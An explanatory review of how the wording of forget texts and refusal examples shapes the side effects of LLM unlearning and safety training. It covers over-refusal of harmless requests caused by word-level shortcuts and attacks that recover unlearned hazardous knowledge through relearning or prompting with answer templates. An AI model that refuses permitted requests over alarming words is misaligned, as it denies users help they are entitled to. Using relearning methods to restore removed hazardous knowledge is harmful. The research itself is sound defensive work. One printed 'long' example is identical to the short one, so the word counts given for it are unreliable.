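# How the Wording of Safety Training Examples Shapes Their Side Effects

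## How safety training learns from its examples, and what counts as a side effect

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then adjust it further, for instance to make it decline dangerous requests, forget a piece of private information, or act on stated principles. They mostly do this by training it on examples rather than writing rules into its code. Each example is a piece of writing with a length, a tone and some stock phrases as well as a message, and training acts on all of these. A *collateral effect*, or side effect, is any change in the model that the developer did not intend, such as forgetting something harmless or refusing to explain how to kill weeds.

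Some examples show the model what it should lose. *Unlearning* is the removal of particular knowledge from a finished model, and it works from a *forget text* that contains this knowledge. Take an invented novelist, Mara Quill. The forget text might answer the question of where and when she was born like this:

> According to the short biography on the back of the book, the author was born in Velden in March 1931.

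A *refusal* is an example reply for the model to imitate. If the question is about opening a neighbour's locked door, the developer supplies the reply "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Going into someone's home without permission is a crime, and it could frighten the people inside." The first sentence is the refusal statement, and the explanation after it is the rationale.

Developers also train models on *documents about an AI's principles*, which read more like ordinary articles than chats. One might include the sentence "The assistant tells buyers about the cracked hinge even when the shop would rather it didn't, because people need the facts to choose well." Another model usually writes these documents in bulk, and training on them is called synthetic document fine-tuning.

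A *contrast pair* is two inputs that should differ in only one respect, such as "Tell the client the truth about the delay" and "Tell the client a lie about the delay". The developer runs the model on both and subtracts one set of activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) from the other. The developer then uses the difference as a *steering vector* to strengthen or weaken a behaviour, so the model imitates neither input. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used the pair "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by a topic such as penetration testing.

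### What the loss does to each token

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At every position it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The *next-token loss* measures how badly it predicted the token that actually came next, and the loss of a whole answer is the sum over its positions:

$$L(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. A position adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. Training changes the model's weights in small steps that lower the sum. Because every token has its own term, imitation raises the probability of every token in the example, including both "I'm sorry" and the reason for the refusal.

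The simplest unlearning method is *gradient ascent*, which Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) describe in *SoK*, a survey of the field, as ordinary training with the loss reversed, so that each step makes the tokens of the forget text less likely. The reversed loss has no lower bound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, analyzed a simple classifier and found that the updates stay about the same size even on an example the model has already unlearned, so the model keeps drifting from its starting point at a steady rate. In their tests on facts about invented authors, a run that aimed to forget one percent of the data forgot best at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. Models that drift far enough produce gibberish, a failure Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse.

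Zhang and colleagues proposed *negative preference optimization* (NPO) as a repair for gradient ascent, and it is now a common baseline. NPO still pushes down the probability of the unwanted answer, but it multiplies that push by a weight that starts at 1 and fades towards 0 as the answer becomes much less likely than it was under the original model. In a simple classifier, the drift then grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, whereas under gradient ascent it grows in proportion to the number of steps.

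*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) trains a model so that its activations at one layer move towards a fixed random vector for texts it should forget and stay near their original values for texts worth keeping. According to *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024), the model then becomes less confident in its next token and gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

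### Three words out of twenty

If each word counts as one token and punctuation is ignored, the answer about Mara Quill has 20 tokens, of which three carry the fact: "Velden", "March" and "1931". 17 of the 20 loss terms therefore lower the probability of ordinary phrases like "according to the" and "was born in", which the model needs in many other contexts. NPO doesn't change this proportion, because it applies a single weight to the whole answer. RMU has no such terms, but it also treats the forget text as one block and pushes the activations of "the" toward the same target as those of "Velden".

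The seventeen-to-three ratio counts terms but doesn't measure how strongly training pushes on each one. In the classifier that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the push on the right answer's score is proportional to one minus its current probability. By the same arithmetic, if the model is nearly certain of a word, like "the" after "back of", that word's score hardly changes at first and changes faster as its probability falls. A model that has memorised the text is nearly certain of "Velden" too, so that word's score would also hardly change at first.

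In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) used NPO to make a model forget five percent of a set of invented authors, and a combined score for its remaining knowledge fell from 0.76 to 0.11. They attribute the drop to applying NPO indiscriminately to whole answers. Wu and Zhou (2026) make the same criticism in *Unlearning What Matters*, arguing that a few tokens supply the useful signal for forgetting and the rest are noise that interferes with what the model should keep. However, their proof assumes this division rather than deriving it. When Zhou, Zytko and colleagues applied NPO to the unwanted words alone, the model still lost most of its score, so the 17 ordinary terms can't explain all of the damage.

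The standard remedy is to train the model at the same time on a *retain set*, a collection of texts it should still handle well, raising their probability as in ordinary training. On a task of forgetting ten percent of the authors, Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2, which unexpectedly improved the forgetting as well as the general score. They conjecture that the retain texts preserve grammar and answer templates while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives a fluent wrong answer, much like a model that had never read about the author. Between 2 and 5, the general score kept rising but the forgetting got worse.

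That turn for the worse has a fairly clear explanation. Training makes "was born in" more likely on the retain set and less likely on the forget set, and both updates change the same weights. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) defines this conflict for each token of a forget text. It considers the best compromise that any setting of the weights could reach between keeping the retain loss at its minimum and driving the forget loss on that token to its floor. The remaining shortfall is small for a name or a date, but large for what the paper calls structural tokens, which are function words and generic phrases. Because the compromise is already the best available, giving the retain set more weight cannot remove the shortfall. It can only reduce the damage to the model's language by making the forgetting less complete.

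A retain set also protects mainly what it covers. Li and colleagues tested a relative of RMU called CUT, which pushes activations along the novice–expert difference instead of towards a random vector, and used Wikitext, a body of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, where guessing gives 25. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent, but the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues had collected texts on neighbouring subjects to retain, but left them out because the method worked better with retain texts quite unlike the forget texts, since these did not reteach the removed knowledge. Wikitext is still used as a retain set, for instance in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

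### Length, stock phrases and variety

*Verbosity* is the amount of text in an example beyond what is needed to state the target content. "Velden, March 1931" answers the question about Mara Quill in three words, and the longer answer uses 17 more words to give the same fact.

*Boilerplate* is wording that recurs with little change across many examples. Suppose a forget set covers forty authors and every answer opens with "According to the short biography on the back of the book". A developer could remove the boilerplate without changing the facts or length of the answers by writing forty different eleven-word openings.

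*Paraphrase diversity* is the number of different wordings and sentence structures that convey the same content. Training five times on one sentence about Velden gives low diversity. Training once on each of five sentences that state the same fact differently, such as one beginning "Velden was the author's birthplace", gives higher diversity with the same number of examples.

In practice, the three tend to change together. Cutting the stock opening, for example, makes the text both shorter and less uniform, so simply comparing long texts with short ones cannot show which change mattered. Separating the effects requires an *ablation*, an experiment that alters one component and holds the rest fixed.

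Examples can also become uniform unintentionally when a model writes them. For *TOFU*, the source of the invented authors in the experiments above, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) first asked GPT-4 for fifty authors without specifying any details. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, with 1975 especially common, and the book titles were full of "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". The final dataset was far more varied because the researchers specified the birthplace, genre and other attributes in the prompt.

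### When a shared feature passes for the target

Repetition can also do harm when training doesn't make any word less likely. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout but could only guess when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location. Shape would also have fitted the training pictures, as would the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data showed that shape was the intended rule. More data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem.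 If nearly every photographed cow stands on grass, grass remains a good predictor of cows however many such photographs are added.

Refusal training can reproduce this set-up. If every request the model learns to refuse contains a word like "bomb", and every reply opens with the same apology, then "refuse dangerous intentions" and "apologise at alarming words" fit the examples equally well. Contrast pairs can have the same problem, for example when the honest half is always the longer one.

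Finished models show signs of such a rule. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) attribute refusals of plainly safe questions to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. In *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated how strongly single words influence whether a model labels a question "safe" or "unsafe". In two chat models, "kill" had about the same influence in a question about killing a person as in one about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program). This is evidence that the models rely on the word, but it doesn't show which feature of their training examples taught them to. Finding that out requires editing the examples and retraining, as Kim and Kim (2026) did with refusal statements in *Refuse without Refusal*.

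### How researchers measure side effects

The most direct check for side effects is whether the model still knows what it should. The TOFU benchmark has 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. A model learns all of them and must then forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. The tests cover the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world, which are progressively less related to what the model must forget. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language-model unlearning. Wording complicates the scoring, because a model fine-tuned on one phrasing of an answer may give that phrasing an inflated probability. Maini and colleagues therefore compare a paraphrase of the correct answer with wrong answers in a similar format.

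WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, contains roughly four thousand multiple-choice questions on knowledge closely related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The goal is a low score, but a low score means little unless the model still does well on other subjects. Which knowledge the model should keep depends partly on the aims of the training. Li and colleagues regard the loss of introductory virology knowledge as excessive, but they also point out that scientific knowledge often helps both defenders and attackers.

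Researchers use general ability tests such as MMLU to check for broader damage, but one test is not enough. When Li and colleagues tried LLMU, an older unlearning method, on Zephyr-7B, the model scored 45.2 percent on MMLU, which is poor but well above guessing. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.00.

Researchers measure false refusals by sending the model harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest has 250 of these, all written by hand, plus 200 similar but dangerous requests to catch models that comply with everything. Llama 2, a 2023 chat model, fully refused 38 percent of the safe requests and partially refused another 21.6 percent. Without its original system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a chat, the figures fell to 14 and 15.6 percent, so a refusal rate depends on the set-up as well as the training. OKTest has 300 harmless questions that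 GPT-4 wrote around a list of sensitive words and Shi and colleagues checked by hand. Scores also depend on how researchers count partial answers. Kim and Kim count partial refusals and overcautious replies as failures to comply, which is stricter than looking for an apology.

All of these tests can detect harm from badly worded examples, but the proposed remedies conflict. A developer could cut the answer about Mara Quill to three words, or add text by restating the fact in ten ways so that no single phrase receives the whole training update. A fuller rationale makes a refusal longer and perhaps clearer about what is wrong with the request. Wording may hardly matter compared with the choice of texts, or it may be better to keep the texts and exclude the ordinary words from the loss.

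## The case for short forget examples, and for masking tokens instead

The argument for short forget texts starts from evidence that unlearning becomes easier to reverse once it has damaged the model even slightly. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, made 50 unlearning runs and then attacked each model by training it on other facts from the same field. Knowledge that a model lost before its retain loss had risen by 0.1 percent stayed lost, while knowledge it lost after that point usually came back. They attribute this to the later steps breaking general representations, meaning patterns of activation that many texts share. Because the attacker's texts use the same patterns, training on them repairs the damage and restores the forgotten facts. If this is right, padding in a forget text both harms the model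 and makes the forgetting easier to undo.

### Three plain sentences per question

Sondej and Yang wrote their forget texts accordingly. They started with a set of WMDP questions from which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had removed duplicates and tests of skill in 2024. Because many of the correct answers were convoluted and consisted mostly of harmless words, they kept only questions whose correct answer was shorter than 60 characters. That left 189 biology and 298 cybersecurity questions. For each question, GPT-4.1 wrote 20 simple sentences paraphrasing the tested fact, under instructions to add nothing unnecessary. The final corpus uses three of the 20 sentences for each question. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) reused this method.

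Both papers print a sample next to the corresponding texts from an older corpus by Deeb and Roger. The older texts state the fact at greater length, and each then adds a sentence about the need for careful oversight, in nearly the same words every time. Applied to a harmless fact, the older style would look like this:

The capital of France is Paris.

The minimal style would be:

> The capital of France is Paris.

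The first version spends 29 words on a one-word fact and the second spends six.

According to both papers, leaving out unnecessary text "greatly reduces disruption from unlearning", but neither includes a figure for the reduction. The printed evidence is a single question with three sentences in each style, and Sondej and Yang add that for most questions their sentences improved on the old ones by less than in this sample. The ablations in *RepSelect* vary parts of the algorithm, such as the number of passes over the data, but not the wording of the corpus. The claim therefore rests on what the researchers noticed while building their method. They may well be right, but a reader can't tell how large the effect was, or whether it came from the lower word count or from dropping the stock sentence about oversight.

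The claim has some indirect support. Sondej and colleagues split the activations that their biology texts produce in Llama-3.1-8B into *principal components*, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. The top directions corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and "RNA" and to very common words such as "the" and "in". Specific technical content appeared only in lower-ranked directions. The top 50 directions also accounted for 36 percent of the variation on the retain texts, so an update along them would disturb much of what the model should keep, which is the damage that trimming is supposed to limit. However, common words dominated even though these texts had already been trimmed.

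Short sentences also didn't make the older unlearning methods effective. Sondej and Yang tuned two of them on the minimal corpus, stopping each run once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 percent. Neither method lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by more than one percentage point. Their own method, CIR, removes the most common components from the activations and gradients before computing each update. On the same sentences, CIR reduced accuracy after the attack at least 30 times as much as the better of the two older methods, even when those were allowed 30 times as much disruption. The large gains in this work therefore come from the filtering, and it is unknown how much the wording contributes.

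Using more than three of the 20 sentences made unlearning worse, which both papers say is "probably because the first sentences are higher quality". They give no figures here either, and the explanation is a guess. Extra sentences also mean extra updates on the words they all share, which could do harm even if every sentence were equally good. Training on three sentences drawn at random from the 20 would distinguish between the two explanations. The finding is some evidence against the view that a forget set should state each fact in many different ways, though the later sentences a model writes may add little useful variety.

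### Textbook prose as a forget set

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, did nearly the opposite and got good results. Their procedure needs only the name of a field. GPT-4o-mini lists ten subfields, writes 20 bullet points on each subfield for each of four reading levels, from elementary school to PhD, and expands each of the 800 bullet points into five textbook chapters. The researchers then split the chapters into sentences and keep the 20,000 longest. The published samples run to several sentences each, and much of the text would count as padding in the minimal corpus. For example, one biosecurity sample includes the words "in many Asian cultures, tea is a big part of daily life".

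They compared this textbook set with three others. The expert-curated set was WMDP's own, made of biology papers and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. The filtered set consisted of existing papers from the broader field. For the single-fact set, GPT-4o-mini wrote 20,000 examples, each time when asked for one key fact without introductory phrases. They unlearned each set from Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with three methods: RMU, representation rerouting (which turns activations on forget texts away from their original direction) and Erasure of Language Memory.

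The score is half the percentage drop in accuracy on the hazardous questions plus half the percentage change in general ability, which is usually negative. A model that could only guess on the hazardous questions but kept all its general ability would score about 32 in biosecurity and between 20 and 23 in cybersecurity. The table averages the published results over the six combinations of model and method.

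| Forget set | Biosecurity: score | Biosecurity: change in general ability | Cybersecurity: score | Cybersecurity: change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-curated | 22.4 | −5.2% | 15.0 | −10.2% |
| Textbook | 17.8 | −8.7% | 17.3 | −3.7% |
| Single facts | 8.7 | −3.8% | 14.1 | −2.2% |
| Filtered papers | 14.5 | −16.8% | 7.4 | −9.6% |

The textbook set scores fairly close to the experts' set in biosecurity and higher in cybersecurity, where one very bad run lowers the experts' average. In another test, on the Harry Potter novels, textbook prose about the books scored about 28 on average, compared with about 16 for excerpts from the novels.

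The single-fact set comes closest here to a minimal corpus. It did the least damage to general ability in both fields, partly because it often removed less knowledge. With RMU on Llama-3, accuracy on the biosecurity questions was 71.0 percent before unlearning and 71.2 percent after. In cybersecurity, the two sets were evenly matched. Each beat the other on both forgetting and general ability in two of the six combinations, and in the remaining two, one set did better on forgetting and the other on general ability.

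Zhu and colleagues did not control for length in any of these unlearning runs. They cut the samples to 200 words only when they used other models to judge which texts were more relevant to the field. The sets also differ in content and variety, so the results show only that a set of long texts can work well, not that long texts are harmless.

The researchers themselves credit the variety of the texts. When they removed all the planning steps and just asked for chapters on biosecurity, the texts repeated one another more and the average score fell from 17.8 to 14.2. In cybersecurity, the same change made almost no difference. The biosecurity result also depends on the method. With RMU, the more repetitive set scored higher on both models. The average fell because the other two methods did worse with it, especially representation rerouting on Llama-3, which dropped from 21.4 to 5.0.

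The two approaches also have different goals. The minimal sentences restate facts from a known list, and the test covers facts of the same kind. The textbook procedure starts from the name of a field, so its forget set has to affect answers to questions it may never mention. Twenty thousand disconnected facts could easily fail to cover those questions. Poor coverage seems a better explanation of the single-fact set's failures than brevity, although the experiments cannot confirm it.

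### Keeping the text and changing the loss

Trimming requires someone, or some model, to rewrite every text. The rival remedy keeps the text as it is and applies the forget loss only to the tokens that carry the unwanted information. Yüce and colleagues write the common form of this idea as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, z) = \sum_{x \in D_r} \sum_{t} \ell_r(x_t \mid x_{<t}; \theta) + \sum_{x \in D_f} \sum_{t} z_{x,t}\, \ell_f(x_t \mid x_{<t}; \theta)$$

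Here $D_r$ is the retain set, $D_f$ is the forget set, $\ell_r$ and $\ell_f$ are the retain and forget losses on one token, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The new element is $z_{x,t}$, a weight between 0 and 1 for each token of each forget text. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary unlearning, and setting a weight to 0 *masks* that token. In the answer about Mara Quill, the weights would ideally be 1 for "Velden", "March" and "1931" and 0 for the other 17 tokens.

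The methods differ in how they find those weights. The most direct is to ask for labels, as Zhou and colleagues did when they had ChatGPT mark the unwanted words. As a cheaper alternative, they hid each word in turn and had DistilBERT, a small language model, guess it from the rest of the sentence. They counted a word as general if DistilBERT guessed it correctly and as unwanted otherwise.

Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, compare two assistant models, one trained on all the data and the other only on the retain set. If their probabilities for a token differ by more than a threshold, the token probably carries something found only in the forget set. The assistants can be as simple as tables of how often short word sequences occur. On TOFU, using these tables preserved slightly less about the retained authors than using full language models did,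 but more about real people and the wider world. The researchers also apply the loss to the two tokens on either side of each selected one, which brings some ordinary words back in, because early trials suggested that this removes the whole phrase.

*Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. After "was born", the word "in" has few competitors, but the name of the town that follows has many. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, therefore weight each token by its entropy $H$, scaled so that the weights in an answer of $n$ tokens add up to $n$:

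$$w_i = \frac{n\,H_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} H_j}$$

But once a model has memorised the answer, "Velden" has low entropy too. Wu and Zhou acknowledge this, so they also hide the nouns in the question and measure how much the log-probability of each answer token changes. "Velden" should become much less likely once the question no longer names Mara Quill, while "in" should hardly change. Their importance score gives this change a weight of 0.7 and entropy a weight of 0.3. They either unlearn only the highest-scoring tokens or scale every token's loss by its score.

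Yüce and colleagues learn the token weights during unlearning. A small scoring function uses the model's internal state at each token to set that token's weight, which starts at one half. Training alternates between the model and the scoring function, which learns to favour tokens that the model can forget without raising its retain loss. A penalty keeps the share of selected tokens near a chosen budget, since otherwise the function could select all of them or none.

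They also tested how well several methods pick out the informative tokens in TOFU answers. They measured the chance that a method ranks a random informative token above a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The learned scores reached 75 percent, while entropy and picking nouns each reached 67 or 68. A popular scheme that gives more weight to tokens the model is confident about scored 33 percent, worse than guessing.

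### What perfect labels would buy

Yüce and colleagues tested how much it would help to know exactly which tokens matter. They used TOFU and a small Llama model that had to forget a tenth of the dataset's authors, and they treated token labels written by a language model as correct. They also varied the forget loss. Unlike plain gradient ascent, a *saturated* loss stops lowering a token's probability once it reaches a set level.

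| Forget loss | Tokens it applies to | Forgetting | Damage to retained authors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Labelled tokens | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 |
| Saturated | All tokens | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| Saturated | Labelled tokens | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 |
| Saturated, adapted to uncertain weights | Learned weights | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |

Gradient ascent with near-perfect labels for the right tokens did no better than the saturated loss applied to every token. Using the same labels with the saturated loss cut the damage by more than half and raised forgetting from 50 to 90. This is the best evidence that ordinary words in a forget text do harm, because the text stays the same and only the selection of tokens changes. But it comes from single runs on invented authors, and the researchers tuned the settings separately for each method.

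The gains are smaller without perfect labels. On a larger Llama model, the learned weights did 3.5 percent damage to retained authors, compared with 17.3 percent for gradient ascent with a retain set. But RMU, which selects no tokens, did only 1.3 percent damage and forgot nearly as much. Yüce and colleagues say RMU looked much weaker in earlier papers because nobody had tuned it properly. On facts about ten real people in another model, the learned weights did 22.7 percent damage, compared with 26.1 percent for the saturated loss without token selection.

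Koh and colleagues report similar results. When their smallest model forgot a tenth of the TOFU authors, it lost 3.5 percent of its general score with entropy weights and 4.3 percent with plain gradient ascent, and the entropy weights made it forget much better. On a 7-billion-parameter model, entropy weights lowered the general score slightly more than gradient ascent did, by 1.8 percent against 1.3. For WMDP, they chose runs in which every method had lowered MMLU from 45 to about 35 percent, then compared the forgetting. Biology accuracy was 36.5 percent with entropy weighting and 39.8 with gradient ascent, while cybersecurity accuracy was 29.8 with both. Choosing tokens by entropy did not prevent the large loss on MMLU, which is a general exam.

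The improvement that Wan and colleagues report depends on the baseline. Plain gradient ascent lowered the truthfulness score for retained authors to 0.10, while selective unlearning kept it between 0.44 and 0.48. But selective unlearning also trains on the retain set, and gradient ascent with that addition scored 0.39. On facts about the wider world, the unselective version scored 0.73, higher than the 0.57 to 0.62 for selective unlearning.

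### Whether trimming and masking do the same thing

Masking padding is equivalent to deleting it when the padding comes after the words to be forgotten. A language model predicts each word only from the words before it, so later text can't affect those predictions. In the long specimen about Paris, the second sentence comes after the only word that matters. If every token in that sentence has weight 0, it adds nothing to the forget loss, and deleting it produces the same update, apart from any averaging over the length of the text. The stock remarks about oversight in the older corpus also came after the words that mattered, so masking could have removed their influence without anyone rewriting the texts.

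Masking the words before "Paris" removes their loss terms but leaves them in $x_{<t}$, the text from which the model predicts the answer. Training on the masked text therefore lowers the probability of "Paris" after "In the study of European geography, the city that serves as the capital of France is", while training on the trimmed text lowers it after "The capital of France is". In the masked version, the error at "Paris" also flows back through the model's activations at every earlier word, because the model used those words to predict it, so their wording can still affect the update even though they have weight 0.

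Forgetting in one context may not carry over far to another, though this is still an open question. Sondej and Yang measured the similarity between weight updates on a scale where 100 percent means the same direction. The update for the English sentence about Paris had a similarity of 54 percent with the update for the German version, but only 4 percent with the Portuguese one. A long, unusual opening might likewise tie the forgetting to that opening, but they did not test this.

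Even in a trimmed example, the full forget loss applies to each of the five ordinary words in "The capital of France is" unless the developer masks them too.

The two remedies also use different standards for what to keep. Someone trimming a biosecurity text would delete the sentence about tea because it is harmless. An entropy-based method would probably give "tea" a high weight, since many other words could have followed, and a method that picks nouns would also select it. These methods find informative words, which is good enough for TOFU, where the model has to forget every fact about the chosen authors. But when a text mixes dangerous facts with harmless ones, many of the informative words belong to facts the model should keep. Learned weights would protect "tea" only if forgetting it raised the loss on the retain set, which depends on what that set contains.

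None of the experiments described here compares trimming words from the texts with keeping the full texts and masking those words. A fair test would use long and short texts, each with full and masked loss, keep the facts the same, and compare the damage at an equal level of forgetting. The closest evidence is about masking only. When Zhou and colleagues applied NPO to just the unwanted words, the loss on the general words still rose.

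In response, they added a loss term that trains the general words back up. They also replaced NPO, reasoning that a model can make "Velden" less probable by raising its scores for many other words, which distorts its predictions in general. Their replacement lowers the unwanted word's score directly. With both changes, the model kept 70 percent of its utility after forgetting a tenth of the authors. The extra loss term also uses the ordinary words in the forget text as retain data, which trimming cannot do.

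One small experiment suggests that short examples and token masking can leave side effects even when combined. Sondej and Yang took the six-word sentence "The capital of France is Paris" and computed the unlearning update from the word "Paris" alone, so there was no padding left to cut and no ordinary word left to mask. That update still overlapped by 84 percent with the one for unlearning "Madrid" as the capital of Spain, probably because the activations just before the answer mostly represent something general, such as the expectation that a capital's name comes next. The overlap was about 8 percent for more distant facts, such as what salt contains, and zero for "The library is quiet". Overlap between updates is only a proxy for lost knowledge, and the model was small. Sondej and Yang then used a third fact, the capital of Italy, to find the rows and columns of the weight update that the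 facts had in common, and left those out. This reduced the effect on Madrid, relative to the intended effect on a paraphrase of the Paris sentence, from 33 to 5 percent.

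## The case for paraphrasing what is to be forgotten

Trimming and masking reduce the amount of ordinary wording that the forget loss acts on, while paraphrasing reduces the repetition in that wording. Unlearning forty answers with the same opening lowers the probability of that opening forty times. Varying the openings spreads this effect over many phrases without shortening the text.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) arrived at this remedy in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* by studying why forgotten facts come back. In *benign relearning*, a developer makes a model forget something and later fine-tunes it on harmless data that doesn't contain the forgotten facts, yet the model starts giving them again. Yoon and colleagues argue that a sentence form shared with the forgotten text matters more than a shared topic. Researchers had mostly attributed relearning to topic. On that view, a description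 of Harry Potter revives forgotten passages from the novels because the characters are the same.

### The same author or the same question

Researchers took a Llama-2-7B chat model that had learned all 200 invented authors in TOFU and made it forget ten of them. They then tried to recover the authors' full names. The correct answer to one question, about an author born in Kuwait City on 8 September 1956, is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

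For the recovery attempt, they fine-tuned the unlearned model on one of two sets. The topical set contains the other questions about the same ten authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born. The syntactic set contains questions about full names in the same format as the target questions, but for authors the model was supposed to remember. To measure how alike two strings $a$ and $b$ are, Yoon and colleagues used the Levenshtein distance $d(a, b)$, the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one into the other:

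$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d(a, b)}{\text{length of the longer string}}$$

Identical strings score 1. The average similarity to the target questions was 0.4513 for the syntactic set and 0.2349 for the topical set.

The syntactic set brought back more names than the topical set under all three unlearning methods tested, which were gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB alternates between keeping the model close to its original outputs on the retain set and pushing it away from them on the forget set. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the topical set recovered no names, while fine-tuning on the syntactic set recovered some within a few updates. In one comparison, 23 steps on the syntactic set brought back 80 percent of the names, while 47 steps on the topical set brought back none. Neither set produced any names in a model that had never learned about the ten authors, so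 the recovered names must have survived in the unlearned model's weights.

The topical set's failure is surprising because its examples contain the names. One of its answers is "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait." However, the syntactic set shares more than syntax with the target questions, because it also trains the model to respond to details of a birth with a person's name. An unlearned model that has stopped doing this could simply be relearning to do it.

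In the first of two further experiments, Yoon and colleagues made a Llama-2-7B model without chat training forget ten pieces of Harry Potter trivia. Fine-tuning it afterwards on passages about Harry Potter had little effect, even though the passages answered five of the ten questions at least in part. Fine-tuning it on similar questions about other fictional worlds, such as one about Frodo Baggins's birthday, raised the scores sharply, sometimes above their level before unlearning. Recovered memories alone can't explain scores that high, so the fine-tuning probably also made the model better at answering short questions.

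The second experiment used a passage about two enzymes from the biology papers in WMDP's forget set. Yoon and colleagues replaced its key terms with unrelated words such as "stalactites" and "kayaks", then fine-tuned the unlearned model on the altered passage. After about 24 steps, the model answered questions about the original passage almost as well as before unlearning. Fine-tuning on nonsense questions modelled on the test questions restored much less accuracy, so practice at answering questions can't fully explain the recovery. But the altered passage, unlike the nonsense questions, still included the name of one of the enzymes several times, so topic may be a cause here too.

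### An older result about topic

The belief that topic matters most rests partly on BLUR, a 2025 benchmark that sorts fine-tuning texts by how closely they relate to what was forgotten. For Harry Potter, the closest texts describe Harry himself, the next are about wizards and magic in general, and the most distant are Lorem Ipsum, a dummy Latin filler text. BLUR reported that closer texts brought back more of the forgotten material.

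They had trained on each set for one epoch, or one pass through the data. Larger sets therefore gave the model more updates, so the sets differed in amount of training as well as topic. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a score taken at the end could miss the peak. Yoon and colleagues trained on every set for the same number of steps and recorded the highest score each run reached. Most of the advantage of related texts disappeared, and on the Harry Potter questions Lorem Ipsum recovered about as much as the texts about Harry.

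This is good evidence that the older ranking depended heavily on the number of updates, but weaker evidence that syntax matters. In the Harry Potter test, the similarity scores were 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18 from the closest topic to the most distant, so the measure barely distinguishes English prose from dummy Latin. In the other two benchmarks that Yoon and colleagues reanalyzed, the texts closest in topic were also the closest in form, so either topic or form could explain the remaining recovery.

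### The template goes before the name

The stronger part of their case concerns what unlearning does to each part of an answer. The answer about Al-Kuwaiti begins "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City", continues with the date, and ends with his name. Yoon and colleagues call the name the *keyword* and the phrasing before it the *template*. They compared the average loss on the two kinds of token:

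$$\text{Loss ratio} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{template}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{keyword}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means both parts are equally unlikely on average under the model, and a higher ratio means unlearning has suppressed the template more. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning. Yoon and colleagues attribute the rise to the fixed phrasing of both questions and answers, which repeatedly steers updates toward the same patterns.

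They then tested whether the name was still in the model. When they gave the unlearned model the question followed by the whole template, up to the word "is", it supplied the correct name about 90 percent of the time, more often than when it had only the question. Unlearning had mostly stopped the model from starting the answer, but the model could still finish it when given the beginning.

This may also explain relearning. Fine-tuning on other authors' names teaches the model to begin "The full name of the author is" again, and after those words it gives the old name. It also explains some of the collateral damage, since answers about the remaining 190 authors use many of the same phrases. Much of the training pressure in these answers fell on the template, which counting the loss terms in the answer about Mara Quill couldn't have shown.

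### Rewording the questions

Yoon and colleagues call their remedy *syntactic diversification*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the target questions in many forms, and discarded rewrites that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another. The rewritten question about Al-Kuwaiti opens with "Someone born in Kuwait City" and ends with "do you know who it was?" The average similarity between the forget questions and the syntactic set fell from 0.4513 to 0.2241.

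When the researchers repeated the unlearning with gradient ascent, the loss ratio settled at about 1. When given the template, the model supplied the name 30 percent of the time after 25 steps and never at later checkpoints. After 50 steps, fine-tuning on the syntactic set recovered no names. Rewrites by Llama-3-8B, a small open model, protected against relearning nearly as well as those by GPT-4o.

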